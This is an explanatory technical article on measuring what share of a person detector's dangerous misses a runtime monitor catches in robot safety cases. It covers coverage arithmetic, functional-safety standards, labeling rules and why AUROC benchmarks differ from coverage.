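# Measuring what fraction of person-detector failures a runtime monitor catches

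## Person detectors, runtime monitors and the quantity to be measured

A person detector is a program that finds people in camera images. Developers of industrial robots want to use such detectors in place of fences and light barriers, because a robot that stops only when somebody is near can run at full speed the rest of the time. But a detector sometimes misses a person, and its output doesn't show that it has. One remedy is a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the detector's output looks unreliable.

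The monitor is imperfect as well, so whoever writes the safety case (the documented argument that the robot is safe enough to run) has to quantify how well it works. The most important measure is the monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous misses for which it raises an alarm in time. A miss is dangerous if the undetected person is where the robot could hurt them and the miss lasts long enough to matter.

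### How a detector misses someone

Most current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which annotators had drawn a box around every person. For each image, the network produces many candidate boxes and gives each one a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for content that looks more like a person. The detector discards boxes that score below a set threshold, such as 0.5, then merges those that overlap. The robot's controller receives a list of the detected people and their positions. This process repeats many times a second. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a small detector on a drone to look for people on a landing site, and it processed up to 15 images a second.

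A person can be missing from that list because the network proposed a box and scored it too low, or because it never proposed one. Lowering the score threshold recovers some of the people whose boxes scored too low, but it also adds boxes around coat racks and trolleys, and it does nothing for people who never got a box. In both cases the controller receives a list without that person in it, and if nobody else is in view, the list is empty, exactly as it would be for an empty floor. A controller can detect a cut camera cable because the images stop arriving, but after a miss the system appears to be working normally.

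Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, tested a detector that guards a robot arm in a laboratory copy of a production hall. It missed 1,897 of the 7,532 annotated persons in 2,520 frames, about one in four. They had deliberately filled this test set with hard cases, so the miss rate is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary shift. The detector missed people because they were half hidden behind a box they were carrying, were crouching or lying down, or wore a fire protection suit or other clothing that the training images lacked.

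Misses of this sort tend to persist across frames. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that if the detector misses a person in 25% of frames, it will miss them in nine consecutive frames only about four times in a million. As they note, this assumes that the frames are statistically independent and that there are no systematic errors. That assumption seems very unlikely to hold for the causes they list, because someone kneeling to tie a shoe, for example, looks much the same in all nine frames.

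### What a monitor checks

Monitors differ mainly in where they get their data, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of them that way. The simplest source is the input image. Torens and colleagues compute four measures for each frame: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which stands in for contrast. They compare these with the distribution of the same measures over the training images and treat a frame beyond a cutoff distance as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the detector's training images. Such a monitor is likely to catch failures caused by a dark hall or a blurred lens, but unlikely to catch the detector missing a worker who kneels in good light, because the image as a whole is ordinary. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution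 inputs are not, and they want researchers to judge monitors by the detector errors they find.

Other monitors compare the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between image and boxes, with patterns recorded during training. Unlike the raw pixels, these values reflect how this particular network processes the image. Choosing which layer to read is difficult because, according to Ferreira and colleagues, the best choice changes from dataset to dataset and the field has no settled guidance.

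A monitor can also check the detector's boxes and raise an alarm on flicker, when an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. This helps with a person whom the detector finds intermittently, but a person it never finds produces neither a box nor a low score for the monitor to check. Scores are also a doubtful signal, because networks can be wrong with high confidence.

A second sensor can help catch a person for whom the detector drew no box, but it requires more hardware. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes one monitor that compares the detections from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible missed person, and another that checks the network's output against lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Kurzidem and colleagues add a cheaper second channel by running classical motion detection, which involves no learning, on the cameras they already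 have. This may pick up a crouching worker whom the network misses, but presumably not one who keeps still.

This evidence is not enough for a buyer to choose a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across the literature. In their own earlier comparison, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. These discrepancies are a fair reason to measure a monitor's performance on the machine in question.

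Whatever data it uses, a monitor typically reduces them to one number and raises the alarm when that number crosses a threshold. This alarm threshold is separate from the detector's score threshold. What the alarm triggers depends on the machine. Ferreira and colleagues list a switch to a simpler controller, a handover to a human and emergency braking, but note that braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway. A robot arm bolted to the floor is an easier case because it can usually stop or slow down, although this reduces production.

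### Four outcomes and one ratio

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied the general arrangement in which a primary component does the work and a checker tests its output for errors. They distinguish four possible outcomes on each occasion, which also apply to a detector and its monitor.

| | Monitor quiet | Monitor raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector has missed nobody** | Correct and quiet | False trip |
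| **Dangerous miss** | Uncaught miss | Caught miss |

A miss counts as uncaught if the alarm comes too late to help. A detector can also report a person who is not there. This error reduces production but hurts nobody, and it does not count as a miss.

Coverage concerns the bottom row only:

coverage = P(alarm in time | dangerous miss)

The vertical bar reads "given". Popov and Strigini define the coverage of a checker in the same way, as the probability that it flags a failure, given that the failure occurs. They also separate complete checkers, which by design flag every error and nothing else, from partial ones. If a program computes a reversible function, for example, a complete checker can run the inverse and see whether the original input comes back. No such check exists for a detector's output that a picture contains no person. Person-detector monitors are therefore partial checkers,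 and the only way to learn what fraction of failures they miss is to count.

Take an invented palletising cell, in which a robot arm stacks boxes on pallets with no fence around it. A camera overlooks the zone around the arm, and the detector's output slows or stops the robot when somebody walks in. The engineers count in encounters, an encounter being one person's continuous presence in the watched zone, from entry to exit. Their test recording holds 10,000 encounters. Comparing the detector's output with an independent account of where people really were, they find 120 dangerous misses, no two of them in the same encounter. The monitor raised its alarm in time for 102 and failed to do so for 18. Coverage in the recording is 102/120, or 85%. (How far the true value might lie from 85% is a matter for confidence bounds.)

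Coverage is 85% regardless of how the other 9,880 encounters divide between "correct and quiet" and "false trip". A monitor that sounded its alarm constantly would reach 100%, so a coverage figure means little without the false-trip rate. That rate needs a stated unit because false trips can also happen when the zone is empty and there is no encounter to count them against.

What the safety case ultimately needs is the rate of uncaught misses, and coverage supplies one of its two factors:

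uncaught-miss rate = miss rate × (1 − coverage)

In the cell, the detector misses a person in 120 of 10,000 encounters, or 1.2%. The monitor fails to catch 15% of those misses, so the rate of uncaught misses is 1.2% × 0.15 = 0.18%, or 18 in 10,000 encounters. Halving the miss rate to 0.6% would reduce the uncaught rate to 0.09%, and so would raising the monitor's coverage from 85% to 92.5%.

The identity follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not assume that the detector and the monitor fail independently. It gives a wrong result only when an input is wrong. Coverage depends on which misses the detector makes, so a figure measured with another detector cannot be used. The monitor's overall accuracy cannot be used either. Suppose a different monitor in the same cell is right in 99% of the 10,000 encounters and so makes 100 errors. Its coverage is 100% if all the errors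 are false trips, but only 17% if they are all uncaught misses, because it has then caught 20 of the 120 misses. AUROC, the usual benchmark score, also cannot replace coverage. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged over all thresholds.

Popov and Strigini similarly question the trust that software engineers place in checkers. Because a checker is usually simpler than the component it checks, people infer that the two will fail on different occasions. Experiments and theory both showed that the same inference about independently developed programs was unfounded. A monitor that uses the same camera image as the detector, for example, also can't see a person hidden behind a stack of pallets.

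### Diagnostic coverage in functional safety

The ratio is older than learned detectors. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure can injure people, and it has long rated the self-tests of switches, relays and controllers by their diagnostic coverage, or DC. The glossary entry wenglor's *DC*, from a maker of industrial sensors, gives the definition in plain words:

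DC = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Because the definition uses rates, frequent failures weigh more. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the example of a circular saw's guard door. Diagnostics detect 60% of the dangerous failures of the door's proximity switch and 75% of those of the contactor, the heavy relay that cuts power to the motor. The contactor fails about ten times as often as the switch, so the weighted average is 73.6%, close to the contactor's own figure. Monitor coverage is weighted in the same way, so a monitor that catches most rare misses but few common ones will have low coverage.

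ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates DC as none below 60%, low from 60% to just under 90%, medium from 90% to just under 99%, and high from 99%. (Lundteigen's text labels the 73.6% medium, but by her own table it is low.) IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, uses the same 60%, 90% and 99% as the maximum DC a designer may claim for diagnostic techniques rated low, medium and high, respectively.

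The DC band can determine which safety functions a design may be used for. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (least reliable) to e. In Lundteigen's summary, a design with two redundant channels, each lasting 10 to 30 years on average before a dangerous failure, reaches level c if its DC is low and level d if its DC is medium. Level c permits up to three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d permits fewer than one.

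ISO 13849-1, now in its fourth edition (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2023), classifies a monitoring system used for diagnostics as a safety-related part in its own right, so a designer cannot leave the monitor out of the assessment. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed in mid-November 2026, when the 2010 edition was still the published one. For the new edition, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) lists new requirements on diagnostic functions in Part 2 and a clarification on artificial intelligence in the scope of Part 1. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

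Safety engineers disagree about applying the term "diagnostic coverage" (DC) to learned perception, because a missed person is not a hardware fault. No part has broken, and the detector will probably miss the same person in the same pose again. Monitor coverage uses the same arithmetic as DC, but a measured 85% is not enough by itself to give the palletising cell a "low" DC rating under ISO 13849-1.

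### Recall, and the other meaning of "coverage"

The detector's own success rate is its recall, the share of the people present that it finds. Torens and colleagues write it as TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of people found and FN the number missed. In the test by Kurzidem and colleagues, recall was 75% (5,635 out of 7,532), counting each person in each frame separately. For the palletising cell, it is 98.8% if an encounter counts as a success when it contains no dangerous miss. Adding a monitor does not change that figure, because the monitor only stops the robot and does not find people.

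This is confusing because monitor coverage is also a recall. For monitors, Ferreira and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of invalid inputs that the monitor rejects. This is the same as coverage as defined above if the invalid inputs are the dangerous misses and only rejections that come in time count. "A recall of 85%" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the detector or the monitor.

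In research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer when it is unsure, "coverage" has a second meaning: the share of inputs that the model accepts. A monitor that never raises an alarm has 100% coverage in this sense, even though it catches no misses. In the palletising cell, 102 alarms with no false trips would leave 9,898 of the 10,000 encounters accepted, a selective coverage of 98.98%. Each encounter with a false trip would lower that figure without changing the 85% of misses caught. A figure of 99% coverage on a data sheet may therefore mean only that the monitor seldom stops the machine.

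## Deciding what counts as a dangerous miss and as a catch

The palletising cell's 85% depends on rules its engineers had to set before counting: how near the robot a person must be and how long the detector must miss them for the miss to count as dangerous, and when an alarm comes too late to count as a catch. With other rules, the same recording can give a coverage of 70% or 94%. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that such choices are assumptions about safety and that researchers rarely state them. They also object that the older theory of checkers treats an output as either right or wrong, whereas a person detector may find three people out of four, and missing the fourth may or may not matter.

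### Where the person is

Benchmarks tend to select people by how they look in the image. The most common test of pedestrian detectors, the "reasonable" subset of a collection of street scenes called CityPersons, keeps only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene in which this rule drops a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. The paper instead defines a foreground by braking distance. At 30 km/h it extends 22 m: 12 m for braking, 4 m travelled while the software processes the image, 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car and 2 m in reserve.

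Of the four trained network designs, the same one had the lowest miss rate on the reasonable subset and in the new foreground zone, but the order of the others changed. The design with the highest miss rate on the reasonable subset had the second lowest in the foreground, although the confidence intervals there overlap heavily. Most people in the reasonable subset are far away. Among the clearly visible people in the test images, 348 were in the foreground and 1,269 in the background.

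For a robot arm, the equivalent zone is the arm's reach plus the distance a person can walk while the arm comes to rest. Drawing the zone too large can inflate coverage. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a template for safety cases about perception, defines hazardous errors as sequences of errors that lead to harm in a given situation, and notes that including some harmless errors poses no safety risk. That is true of the paper's crash-rate bound, which only becomes more pessimistic, but not of coverage. Suppose the cell's engineers extend the zone to the whole hall and find another 380 misses, all of people far from the robot, and the monitor catches 370 of them. Coverage rises to 472/500, or 94%, but the monitor still fails to catch the same 18 misses in the original zone.

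A definition can also be too narrow. To check for this, Salay and colleagues suggest simulating random scenarios and confirming that the definition covers every scenario that ends in a crash. The same check would work for contacts with a robot arm.

Partly hidden people need an explicit rule. In the test images of Feifel and colleagues, objects or other people obscured 932 of the 2,549 annotated pedestrians. Detectors miss such people much more often. One detector listed in their paper has an average miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on heavily occluded pedestrians. Their own foreground also leaves these people out, which would be a mistake in the cell, where the arm can hit a worker behind a stack of pallets as easily as one in the open. Suppose 10 of the 18 uncaught misses are people behind pallets, and the engineers drop them because no camera could have seen them. Coverage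 becomes 102/110, or 93%. Dropping them may be defensible if a pressure mat protects that spot, but the engineers then have to state in the safety case that it relies on the mat for those ten people.

### How well the box must fit, and how sure the detector must be

Most studies decide whether a detector has found someone by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box divided by the total area they cover. The usual minimum is 0.5. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, or about 17 cm for a standing person half a metre wide. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) requires 0.7 for finding a runway from a landing aircraft, which would allow a shift of only about 9 cm for the same person.

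Such a rule is too strict for a robot that stops whenever anybody is in the zone. It counts a box that is 20 cm off as a miss, even though the robot stops. It does the same with a box around the visible head and shoulders of a worker behind a pallet, if the annotator drew the whole body. A rule based on distance can be too lenient. A tolerance of 3 m, which one monitor for cars uses, could match a worker beside the arm with a box outside the zone.

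It seems better to count badly placed boxes separately from missed people. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, has one requirement for missed pedestrians and another that position be accurate to within 50 cm. Feifel and colleagues sort unmatched boxes into those of the wrong size, those near a person but misplaced, and "ghosts" unrelated to anyone. In the cell, a badly placed box should count as a dangerous miss only if it would lead the controller to let the robot move too fast for the person's actual position.

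The set of misses also depends on the detector's score threshold, so *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) gives pedestrian miss rates at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which each of their 44 detectors missed nobody in the foreground. That threshold varied widely, even between training runs of the same design, and seven detectors still missed someone at 0.01. At thresholds that eliminated foreground misses, detectors produced at least 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about one for every two images.

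Lowering the detector's threshold can reduce coverage without making the cell less safe. Suppose the lower threshold recovers 60 of the 120 people the detector had missed, and all 60 are among the 102 whose misses the monitor caught. This is plausible for a monitor that looks for low scores. Coverage falls from 102/120 (85%) to 42/60 (70%), but the number of uncaught misses stays at 18. The engineers therefore have to measure coverage at the threshold the cell will use, and report the miss rate next to it.

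### How long a miss must last

Detectors often lose a person for a single frame and find them again in the next. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) treats this as a distinct fault, but at 15 frames a second a one-frame miss lasts less than a tenth of a second, and few robots could do harm in that time.

Published limits on misses differ because the machines differ. In the driving scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker, which carries detected objects over from frame to frame, loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts an error as persistent if it is present in 10 of 15 frames, because 15 frames at 30 frames per second correspond to a reaction time of about half a second. The SMIRK safety case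 is stricter, requiring that in 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten per second, the detector miss any given pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image.

Whether to count consecutive missed frames or the share of frames missed depends on what runs between the detector and the controller. A detector that finds a worker in every ninth frame never misses nine in a row. If a tracker fills the gaps, the worker is always in the controller's input, but if the controller acts on raw detections, the worker is missing from its input 89% of the time. It is safest to look for misses in the output the controller acts on.

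Raising the minimum duration of a miss can increase or decrease coverage. Coverage will increase for a monitor that needs several frames to react but decrease for one that responds to flicker, which probably does best on short, intermittent misses.

### Label rules in published studies

Studies of monitors combine these choices in a single label. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, label a photograph unsafe if the detector misses any person in it. They don't define a zone, so missing a spectator in the background counts as much as missing someone in front of the camera. They acknowledge that this all-or-nothing label may be too coarse for some uses. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, use a zone, a corridor in front of a car with a lidar-based detector. Their label covers any road user in the corridor, but doesn't identify who was missed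 or distinguish a missing box from a badly placed one. Their monitor's AUROC changed when they varied the matching distance between 1 and 4 m.

Dario and colleagues call an image wrong if the detector misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. This makes sense for a landing aid, but it cannot give coverage as defined here, because flagging a detection where there is no person would count as a catch. *LFA* (2026) labels a frame as an error if any object goes unmatched. Earlier work used mean average precision, an accuracy score averaged over object classes, which can hide an individual miss.

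The table includes one older rule, from Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*.

| Study | What makes an image or frame a failure | Match | Where | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Any person missed | IoU 0.5 | Whole image | 0.5 |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Any road user missed | Centres within 3 m | 50 m ahead, 5.5 m to each side | 0.1 |
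| Dario and colleagues | Runway missed or falsely reported | IoU 0.7 | Whole image | 0.695 |
| Schwaiger and colleagues | Any person missed | IoU 0.5 | Whole image | Best balance of precision and recall |

All four rules judge one image or frame at a time, so none has a minimum duration.

### The Fraunhofer body-part monitor

Schwaiger and colleagues counted the same monitor's catches in two ways. Their 2023 figures are out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

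The idea is that a detector may fail to recognise a whole person while a hand or a head remains easy to find. A second detector looks for eight kinds of body part. The monitor then compares every body part with every person box. If a part's overlap with each person box is less than a set share of the part's own area, the part belongs to nobody the detector has found, and the monitor raises an alarm. (It also raises a separate alarm for a person box that contains no body parts, which worked less well.)

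They tried a separately trained body-part detector and a single network trained on people and parts together. For comparison, they built a baseline monitor that used a second ordinary person detector. All the networks learned from 13,483 images in a dataset called DensePose. The test images were 11,691 photographs from COCO and 2,971 from Pascal VOC, two standard collections. The share of COCO images with a missed person in which the monitor raised the alarm was:

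| Network design | Second person detector | Separate part detector | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% (373 of 3,885) | 44% (1,698 of 3,885) | 52% (1,982 of 3,834) |
| YOLOX | 20% (646 of 3,221) | 40% (1,283 of 3,221) | 45% (1,422 of 3,165) |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% (132 of 3,903) | 42% (1,651 of 3,903) | 52% (2,069 of 3,975) |

On Pascal VOC the ranges were 6–23%, 33–43% and 45–49%. The second person detector probably did badly because it had learned from the same images and missed the same people. It also raised fewer false trips. With FCOS, it raised them in 0.7% of the images without a missed person, against 6.3% for the separate part detector and 4.5% for the joint network. The joint network detects people itself, so its column covers a somewhat different set of misses.

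In these figures, an alarm counts as a catch if the detector missed anyone in the image, even if a chair leg that looked like an arm triggered the alarm. The second rule is stricter and counts a missed person as caught only if one of the unclaimed body parts lies on that person. With FCOS on COCO, Schwaiger and colleagues report that the separate part detector caught 2,352 people and produced 620 ghost parts, which belonged to nobody. The second person detector caught 320 people and produced 42 ghosts.

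In their abstract, they report reducing missed detections "by factors of up to 9". That figure matches the ratio between two monitors' results with Cascade R-CNN, where people caught minus ghosts was 1,079 for the part detector and 119 for the second person detector. It does not mean that misses fell to a ninth. Their table also omits the total number of people missed, so we can't use it to calculate what fraction of them each monitor caught.

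Any of this would be hard to apply to the cell. A photograph doesn't show events over time, so an alarm can't be judged late. The detectors were also used in conditions far from those they were trained in. The FCOS person detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 97.4 on DensePose and 26.6 on COCO.

### Frames, images, people and encounters

Counting by image or frame means checking each one for anyone the detector missed. Counting by person means treating each person in each frame separately, as Kurzidem and colleagues did for the 7,532 people in their test. Counting by encounter means following one person from entry to exit.

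Suppose ten encounters each contain one miss. Nine of the misses last 10 frames each, and the monitor raises no alarm. The tenth lasts 910 frames, about a minute at 15 frames a second, perhaps because someone is kneeling by a pallet, and the alarm is on throughout. The monitor has covered 910 of the 1,000 frames with a miss, so coverage is 91% by frames but only 10% by encounters.

The encounter is a better unit than the frame for a safety claim, because accidents happen to people. Multiplying the rate of uncaught misses per encounter by the number of encounters per hour gives an hourly rate that the safety case can use. Converting a share of frames into an hourly rate also requires knowing how the missed frames are spread over people. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than they seem to.

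Counting frames has an advantage, which is that longer misses get more weight. If the monitor had caught the nine short misses and not the long one, coverage by encounters would have been 90%, even though one worker was exposed for a full minute. The minimum duration partly answers this objection, since every miss that counts is already long enough to matter. But it would be sensible to list how long each uncaught miss lasted.

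Encounters need some rules of their own. A person who hovers at the edge of the zone could generate a dozen in a minute unless there is a minimum absence before a new one begins. An encounter with several dangerous misses should count as caught only if the monitor catches all of them. (In the cell no encounter has more than one, so counting misses and counting encounters give the same 85%.)

### When an alarm counts as a catch

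An alarm has to leave the robot enough time to stop:

latest useful alarm = earliest possible contact − stopping time − signal delay

If an undetected worker could touch the arm 2 seconds after entering the zone, the arm takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and the signal takes 0.1 seconds to reach it, the deadline for the alarm is 1.2 seconds after entry. The calculation should use the earliest moment the worker could have reached the arm, even if the worker in the recording paused on the way. Giving credit by the fraction of frames covered ignores this deadline. In the 910-frame miss, an alarm that began at frame 401 would cover 56% of the frames but come about 25 seconds too late.

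An alarm that began before the miss counts as a catch if it is still keeping the robot stopped when the miss begins. If the robot was idle for a reason other than the alarm, the engineers should treat it as running, because it may not be idle next time.

The most direct test is to replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as Ferreira and colleagues describe, and see where the monitor averts harm. Guerin and colleagues quantify this comparison with two measures. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves safety, and residual hazard is how far safety still falls short of what a perfect detector would achieve. If an encounter scores 0 when it contains an uncaught miss and 1 otherwise, the cell's safety gain is 102/10,000, or 1.02%, and its residual hazard is 0.18%. Coverage is the safety gain divided by the sum of the two, which is again 85%.

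Sometimes the monitor raises an alarm for an unrelated reason. Suppose a lamp flickers and a brightness monitor stops the robot just as a worker the detector has missed is kneeling beside it. The worker is safe, so this is a catch by the definition of coverage, but the monitor might not catch the same miss once the lamp is repaired. A monitor that raises alarms often will also make more catches by chance. It seems best to count these catches, record what triggered each alarm, and report a second figure that excludes unrelated alarms. If a light barrier or an operator's emergency stop halted the robot, the stop doesn't count as a catch by the monitor.

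With several people in view, an image-level alarm indicates that the detector has failed somewhere, but not whom it missed. If the alarm stops the robot completely, this is enough, and one alarm can catch two simultaneous misses. If the robot only keeps its distance from the people the detector has found, the alarm does not protect the person it missed.

Crowded images can also make a monitor look better than it is. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, as one would expect, since each additional person is another chance of a miss. A monitor that only responded to crowds could therefore do well on image-level labels yet raise no alarm when the detector misses a worker who walks in alone. That is the worst case for the cell, because there is no second person whose detection would stop the robot, so encounters with a lone person should have their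 own coverage figure.

### What to write down before the test

1. Draw the zone on a floor plan, using the robot's reach and stopping time. Include everyone inside it, however little of them the camera sees, and name the safeguard that justifies any exclusion.
2. Fix the detector version, its score threshold and any tracker. Look for misses in the output that the controller acts on.
3. State how far off a box may be before it counts as a miss, and keep a separate tally of smaller errors.
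4. Give the shortest miss that counts, in seconds, and say whether a single detection in the middle ends it.
5. Count by encounter. Say how long a person must be gone before a new encounter begins.
6. Work out the alarm deadline for each miss from the reference record, the independent account of where people really were.
7. Credit any alarm from the monitor that makes the robot safe by the deadline, and log what triggered it.
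8. Name the person who will settle doubtful cases, and don't show them the monitor's output.
9. Date the document before running the monitor on the test recording. If a rule has to change afterwards, report coverage under both versions.

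## Why benchmark scores do not give monitor coverage

Papers about monitors rarely report coverage, the share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches. Most report AUROC, often for telling unusual images from ordinary ones. AUROC can be far from coverage because the benchmark may count unusual images instead of detector failures, and because AUROC averages over alarm thresholds that include some where alarms would be too frequent for a robot to do any work. A buyer could easily misread "AUROC 95%" as meaning that the monitor will catch 95% of misses.

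### What AUROC measures

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher lowers the alarm threshold from the highest score to the lowest and, at each setting, plots the share of positive cases that raise an alarm against the share of negative cases that do. The area is 1 for a monitor that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that scores at random.

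AUROC is also the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Suppose a monitor gives three misses the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four normal frames the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a miss with a normal frame. The miss at 0.9 outscores all four normal frames, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two, so AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. The calculation uses only the order of the scores and needs no threshold, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing methods whose scores have different scales.

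### How researchers build an OOD benchmark

To build an OOD benchmark, researchers take a network trained on one dataset, use that dataset's test images as the negatives, and use images from other datasets with no categories in common as the positives. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a common choice is to train on the photo collection ImageNet-1K and take the positives from iNaturalist, SUN, Textures and Places. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark suite, sorts the positive datasets into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from the training data, and far-OOD, which are easy.

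Nobody has to check whether the network fails on any of these images. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the best possible OOD score, which is an image's probability under the foreign distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. This ratio depends only on the images. If the engineers of the palletising cell replaced their detector, the misses would change, but an ideal OOD monitor would still give every frame the same score.

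Suppose 30 of the cell's 120 dangerous misses happen in unusual images, for example because a lamp has failed or the lens has fogged. The other 90 happen in ordinary images, where somebody is crouching or half hidden. A monitor that recognised unusual images perfectly would have an OOD AUROC of 100% but a coverage of 25%.

### What a perfect OOD detector catches

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022, published at a conference in 2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested how well out-of-distribution detection substitutes for detecting a network's errors. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong, and argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect such inputs. Their experiments used image classifiers, which give each picture a single label, so the figures don't directly apply to person detectors.

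The experiments used three collections of small images as training data: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the house numbers of SVHN. Each collection was paired with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Three contained new categories, three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make the network fail. There were 27 OOD datasets in total, and testing each with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

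They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to flag every OOD image and nothing else. For new categories, its median recall on the network's real errors was below 0.93 across 18 experiments, so in most of them a detector with a perfect benchmark score missed more than 7% of errors. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks. Precision, the share of alarms that coincided with a real error, was always 1 for new categories, because a classifier can't correctly label a category it doesn't have. Precision was considerably lower for altered images and attacks.

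Even 0.93 probably overstates the OOD detector's performance, because the result depends on how many foreign images the researcher adds. One network in the experiments classified 93.7% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, which leaves 630 errors in 10,000. If the researcher added 10,000 images of new categories, all of them errors, a perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 added, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%. A camera mounted above a robot presumably sees few foreign images, so it is closer to the second case. A perfect OOD detector can also raise many false alarms. At the brightness used in the experiments, the same network still classified about 55% of the images correctly, and the detector would reject all of them.

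Guérin and colleagues also compared six published monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, and the monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection. Outside-the-Box, which accepts only activation values inside boxes drawn around those seen in training, clearly had the highest recall on errors but didn't stand out in the OOD results.

Later work on classifiers found the same gap. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 versions of one network design. GRAM, a method that checks correlations among the network's activations, had an AUROC of about 90% for recognising OOD images but only 50.03%, which is chance level, for telling the network's correct answers from its wrong ones. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, fell from 88% on the first task to 63% on the second. The simplest method, which uses only the network's own confidence, reached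 85% on the second task.

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) report a measure closer to coverage in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. They set each monitor's threshold so that 90% of correctly classified ordinary images passed, then measured the share of errors that raised an alarm. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their monitors caught between 5% and 24% of errors, while random alarms would have caught 10%. Results on German traffic signs were better, but depended heavily on the kind of error. One monitor caught 97% of the errors caused by a change of contrast and 50% of those on unaltered images.

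### The same test on missed people

The most direct evidence for person detectors comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, who count a photograph as a positive case if the detector missed at least one person in it. Their monitor compares two descriptions of each photograph, one from the activations inside the detector, YOLOv8, and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. A trained network turns each description into a list of 64 numbers, which it treats as a direction. The monitor's score is the angle between the two directions. Training on images with known misses reduces this angle when the detector finds everyone and increases it when the detector misses someone.

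They trained it on 90% of a set of 64,115 COCO images, used the other 10% to choose the threshold, and tested it on 2,693 separate images containing 10,777 people. For comparison, they fitted GRAM, KNN and ViM (a third OOD method, which looks for activation patterns that the usual ones can't account for) to images in which the detector had missed nobody. Their main measure is person recall among accepted images, the share of people the detector finds in images where the monitor raises no alarm. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of the images in which the detector missed nobody.

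| Monitor | Trained on known misses | AUROC for misses | Person recall in accepted images | The same, average of six unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | No | 52.5% | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| ViM | No | 53.3% | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| KNN | No | 54.3% | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| DINO features only | Yes | Not reported | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Both sets of features, ordinary output layer | Yes | Not reported | 83.7% | 34.2% |
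| Both sets of features, angle | Yes | 92.9% | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the three OOD methods were hardly better than chance. This makes sense because half-hidden people in street scenes are very common in COCO, so the methods have nothing unusual to find.

The comparison is lopsided because the winning monitor was trained on labelled misses and the OOD methods were not. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two fairer baselines that used the same labels. A classifier using only the DINO features reached 69.1%, so labels alone don't explain the result. A version with both sets of features and an ordinary output layer instead of the angle reached 83.7%, so the angle, which the paper presents as its central idea, adds only 0.8 points. Most of the advantage seems to come from combining miss labels with the detector's own activations, but the paper has no version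 that uses these without DINO, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

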